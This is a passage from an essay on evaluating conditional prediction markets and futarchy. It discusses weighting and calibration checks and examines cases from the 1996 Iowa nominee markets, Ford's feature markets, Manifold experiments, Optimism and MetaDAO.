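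The weights add up to 200 and their squares to about 2,105, so the effective sample size is 200²/2,105, or 19. If individual penalties have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.046, and the true average could easily be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.34. The company should also report the two groups separately, so readers can see that everything it knows about the less-favored options comes from five results.

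The effective sample size can be misleading if the lot never picks an unlikely option. If that option has a 1% chance in each decision, this happens in 37% of runs of 100 decisions. All the weights are then 1.01 and the effective sample size is 100, although half the forecasts, those for the unlikely option, are untested. The sponsor can catch this by comparing the sum of the weights with the number of forecasts, which are 101 and 200 in this example.

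If there was no lottery, the sponsor can use the market's estimate of each condition's probability as a rough substitute. This stops likely conditions from dominating the score, but it doesn't correct for hidden information.

It also helps to score a simple baseline forecast on the same cases, such as the chance forecasters gave Y without assuming any condition. Luck in the outcomes affects both scores, so the difference between them is usually more informative than either score alone.

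### Checks that need no outcome

The forecasts for the branches should average to the unconditional forecast:

P(Y) = q × P(Y|A) + (1 − q) × P(Y|not A).

For the 1,000 firms, the weighted average is 0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 28.75%, or 25.4%. If an ordinary ticket on Y cost 35 cents, at least one price would be wrong, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged.

This check is as weak for a single rare branch as it was for AI forecasts, because even a large error on that branch hardly changes the average. It works better on a complete set of rare branches. If a board is choosing among 50 candidates, each with a 2% chance of being chosen, and every conditional forecast is 10 points too high, their average will also be 10 points too high.

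Causal forecasts can be correct even if their weighted average doesn't match the overall rate. The lottery prices of 33 and 25 cents are both correct, but they average 26.6 cents when weighted by how often boards actually dismiss, while 25.4% of firms beat $100.

A sponsor can also look for days when the chance of the condition changed but nothing else did. For example, a court might rule on a technicality that a dismissal vote can go ahead, raising q from 2% to 20%. The price of a called-off ticket should stay the same. If it jumps, probably nobody had found the old price worth correcting. With joint tickets, the prices of A with Y and A without Y should both rise tenfold, leaving their ratio unchanged. The check doesn't work with news such as a scandal, which can affect the outcome as well as the chance of the condition.

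A good record on A and on Y separately does not guarantee that joint tickets are accurate. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) studied sports markets and found that prices on individual games were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life. This accuracy did not carry over to parlays, which, like a joint ticket on A and Y, pay only if every event happens.

Finally, the sponsor should record how many people traded on each branch, how much they staked, and what it would have cost to move the price by 5 points. If $2 could have moved the price that far, the price reflects little more than the last trader's opinion. Traders often focus on the favorites. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports that when the Filecoin network ran markets on which projects would receive the most and the least funding, traders were notably more active in the market on the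 top 10%.

### Iowa's markets on the 1996 nominees

The best-documented field case is a set of real-money markets at the University of Iowa. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) described them as the only known large-scale example. In February 1996, the Republicans had not yet chosen an opponent for President Bill Clinton. For each possible nominee, one ticket paid $1 times the Republican share of the two-party vote, and another paid $1 times the Democratic share. Both became worthless if somebody else won the nomination. The combined price of the two tickets therefore gave the market's estimate of the chance of that nomination, and each ticket's share of the combined price gave the forecast vote share for its party if that candidate was nominated.

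| Republican nominee | Tickets traded by March 13 | Days with trading | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Dole | 1,777 | 38 | Yes |
| Steve Forbes | 2,985 | 33 | No |
| Lamar Alexander | 1,506 | 15 | No |
| Phil Gramm | 465 | 10 | No |
| Anyone else | 2,158 | 31 | No |

On average, the markets forecast that Dole would lose by 5.2 points, and he lost by 9.2. For the other candidates, the average forecast was a Republican win by 0.9 points, and at least one of those candidates always looked stronger than Dole. Berg and Rietz conclude that the party could have used the prices to nominate someone more likely to win.

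The markets show that people will trade on branches that never happen, since these accounted for 80% of the tickets. But only Dole's branch, which was also the most likely by early March, had a result, so the markets can't show whether the forecasts for the other branches were accurate. Forecasts for unlikely nominees were also hard to read precisely. If a candidate had a 4% chance of nomination, the two tickets together cost 4 cents, and changing the forecast from a 4-point loss to a 4-point win would raise the price of the Republican ticket by only 0.16 cents. Berg and Rietz acknowledge that dividing by such small sums may explain some of the volatility in the other candidates' forecasts.

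The comparison with Dole may also be biased. A candidate who came from behind to win the nomination would probably have shown unusual appeal. The ticket prices reflected a candidate who had shown that appeal, whereas the party in February would have been choosing one who had not yet done so.

Berg and Rietz also argue that Colin Powell, who decided in November 1995 not to run, would have been a strong candidate. For each 1-point rise in the chance that Powell's name would go before the convention, Clinton's chance of winning fell by about 0.04 points. Extrapolating from 0% to 100% gives a total fall of 4.4 points. The effect is modest, and the estimate, like the one from Graham Platner's withdrawal in Maine, assumes that whatever changed Powell's chances affected Clinton's only through Powell.

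### Ford's markets on car features

In 2010, Ford let employees in marketing, engineering and design trade on whether possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would interest enough people in a focus group. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analyzed 48 of these markets, with 5,996 trades over the first 15 days. Every ticket opened at 50 cents and paid $1 if the feature reached the required level of interest.

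Tickets lost 10.6 cents on average. The most popular features were priced about right, but those below 70 cents were much too expensive. The line that Cowgill and Zitzewitz fitted to the trades implies these payoffs:

| Price paid | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 40 cents | 9 cents |
| 50 cents | 26 cents |
| 70 cents | 60 cents |
| 80 cents | 77 cents |

Thin trading doesn't fully explain this, because the pattern persisted after a feature's first 100 trades. Ford's employees also showed some forecasting skill in another market. An overlapping group traded on weekly car sales, and their forecasts had a mean squared error 25% lower than the company expert's, though that difference could be chance.

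Rasmont suspects decision selection bias, in which traders priced even bad features generously because they assumed Ford would test a strange idea only if managers had reason to think it would work. The rival explanation is a flaw in the data. According to the 2013 draft, Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never cancelled trades. Ford later told the researchers that customers had never seen some of the features, and that it may have cancelled those trades rather than paying zero. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) mention an optimism bias only at Google in the published paper's abstract, whereas the draft had also named Ford.

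If the draft was right, the fact that Ford tested a feature revealed nothing about it, so selection bias can't explain the high prices and the traders were too optimistic. If Ford did drop some features, traders may have been right to price only the cases that would reach a focus group. Those prices would then look too high only because the data counted refunds as failures. Selection bias alone would not have made the prices poorly calibrated for the features Ford tested, just as it does not for the 1,000 firms.

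Features trading below 50 cents apparently never succeeded. If Ford had tested ten features that each had a 40% chance of success, the chance of all ten failing would be only 0.6%. So either traders were far too optimistic, or Ford tested very few low-priced features, leaving little data about them. A list of the features the focus groups saw would show which is true.

Ford announced in 2011 that it had decided against the vacuum cleaner and a bike carrier because of trading in these markets. It could have audited such decisions cheaply by showing a few randomly chosen rejected features to a later focus group. But after the first two weeks, Ford began paying traders based on final market prices instead of focus-group results.

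### Small experiments on Manifold

Manifold user NiplavYushtun opened more than ten markets on possible self-experiments, most of which would test whether a supplement improved meditation. NiplavYushtun planned to run the most promising experiment and one picked at random, and to cancel the bets on the rest. The two that went ahead tested vitamin D and the Pomodoro method, which divides work into short timed sessions.

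Thirteen traders in Manifold's *By How Much Does Vitamin D₃ Improve Meditative Absorption* forecast Cohen's d, the difference between treated and untreated days divided by the typical day-to-day variation. The result was −0.14, so meditation went slightly worse on vitamin D.

| Effect (d) | Final market forecast | Forecast assuming no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the result) | 39% | 50% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 41% | 26% |
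| 0.2 to 0.6 | 8% | 22% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 6% | 2% |
| Above 1.0 | 5% | 0% |

The experimenter scored each of the five ranges as a yes-or-no question, using the logarithm of the probability the market gave to what happened. The average score was −0.333, where zero is perfect, and the Pomodoro market scored −0.326. Only one of the five ranges can be right, so a good benchmark is 20% for each, which scores −0.50. The experimenter found the result reassuring by comparing it with a weaker benchmark, answering 50% to every question, which scores −0.69.

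The last column is a harder benchmark. It gives the forecasts of someone who assumed the vitamin did nothing, so that d would vary only by luck, with a standard deviation of about 0.28 for 25 days on vitamin D and 25 on a placebo. Those forecasts would have scored −0.25, beating the market. One result can't establish that the traders were poor forecasters, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on the benchmark.

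The random pick makes this design more useful than Iowa's or Ford's for studying unlikely branches, because an option can get a result even if its forecast is poor. Vitamin D may have been such an option. In September 2024, its market gave a 20% chance of an effect above 0.2, while Manifold's *By How Much Does L-Phenylalanine Improve Meditative Absorption in a Self-Blinded RCT?* gave 39%. The phenylalanine market had only seven traders and 299 units of play money, compared with 11 traders and 704 units for vitamin D. Phenylalanine never got a trial, despite its better forecast.

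Manifold's rock, paper, scissors contest, which the crowd won 4–3, provides even less evidence. The crowd's opponent, Tumbles, could trade until 12 hours before each round closed, so someone with inside knowledge did have a chance to steer the crowd. But every ticket that the site didn't cancel depended on whether the crowd won the series, so the contest produced only one independent result.

The score barely distinguishes skill from luck. A crowd that won 60% of decisive rounds would win a series 4–3 about 16.6% of the time, while a crowd playing at random would do so 15.6% of the time. Reliably detecting an advantage of that size would take about 150 decisive rounds. The contest also provides no results for low-priced moves, because the crowd never played one.

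### Calibration on forecasting sites

Manifold and Metaculus have hosted many conditional questions, but neither seems to publish separate calibration figures for them. Studies of ordinary questions don't provide those figures either. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* collected all the site's resolved yes-or-no markets except cancelled ones, then removed the roughly one third that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. Leaving out cancelled markets excludes conditional markets whose condition never occurred, and those whose condition did occur aren't separated from the other markets.

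Someone with access to the same data could improve on this analysis by identifying the conditional questions, including those whose condition failed, and recording the estimated chance of each condition a fixed time before anyone knew whether it would occur. They could then group the results by that chance and see whether calibration gets worse as it falls. Metaculus would be a useful comparison because forecasters there don't have to tie up any money. If forecasts with unlikely conditions were equally poorly calibrated on both sites, the cause would probably be a lack of research rather than the cost of holding a bet.

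### Futarchy in use at crypto organizations

In 2025, Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, compared futarchy with its existing committee, the Grants Council. Forecasters used play money to predict which projects would most increase the value of assets deposited on Optimism's family of blockchains. Optimism opened the contest on February 27 for three weeks and promised its own tokens to the best forecasters. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the markets and the council each chose five projects, and each project received 100,000 tokens. The markets closed on June 12.

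The projects the markets chose gained more deposits over about three months. However, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that earlier trends in each project's deposits seemed to explain the later growth. It warned that the sample was small and that grants to some projects might have affected others.

We would expect this result if forecasters predicted growth instead of the difference a grant makes. Suppose a large project will gain $10 million with or without a grant, while a small one will gain $2 million with a grant and nothing without. A market on growth after a grant will correctly rank the large project higher, even though the grant adds $2 million to the small project's growth and nothing to the large one's. Asking for two forecasts for each project, one with the grant and one without, would show the grant's expected effect.

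The size of the forecasts was also a problem. In a discussion of Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a critic who was preparing the Grants Council's budget wrote that deposits had grown by about $30 million, an order of magnitude away from the forecast. The critic had a stake in the comparison, but an error that large matters to anyone using the forecasts to set a budget.

One advantage of Optimism's design for an audit is that the Council picks projects for its own reasons, so it may fund some that the markets rated poorly. Their results can then test low forecasts. These projects aren't a random sample, though, since the Council may know things that traders don't.

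MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has run futarchy for longer and for more organizations. It uses the kind of conditional token markets described earlier, and a proposal passes if the token's average price conditional on passing is at least 3% higher than its price conditional on failing. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* counted at least a dozen teams with proposals and noted that the method suits only decisions big enough to move a token's price. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* reported that some well-known users, including Jito and Drift, also kept ordinary token voting. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counted six launches that quarter, up from one in each earlier quarter. MetaDAO had also begun moving part of each new project's trading funds into its decision markets, which should make prices in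 those markets harder to manipulate.

These figures measure adoption, which can grow whether decisions are good or bad. After a proposal passes, we can observe the token's value but not what it would have been if the proposal had failed. Randomly rejecting a few passing proposals, as Hanson suggests, would provide that comparison.

Until then, an auditor can at least check whether the prices are consistent. Suppose that just before the close, a token costs $1.03 conditional on passing, $0.99 conditional on failing and $1.00 in ordinary trading. The ordinary price should be the average of the other two, weighted by the chance of each result, so the implied chance of passing is (1.00 − 0.99)/(1.03 − 0.99), or 25%. But a 4% gap is enough for the proposal to pass, so traders should think passing is nearly certain. If the proposal was almost sure to pass and the ordinary price was right, the price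 conditional on passing should have been close to $1.00, and the auditor should find out who was paying $1.03.
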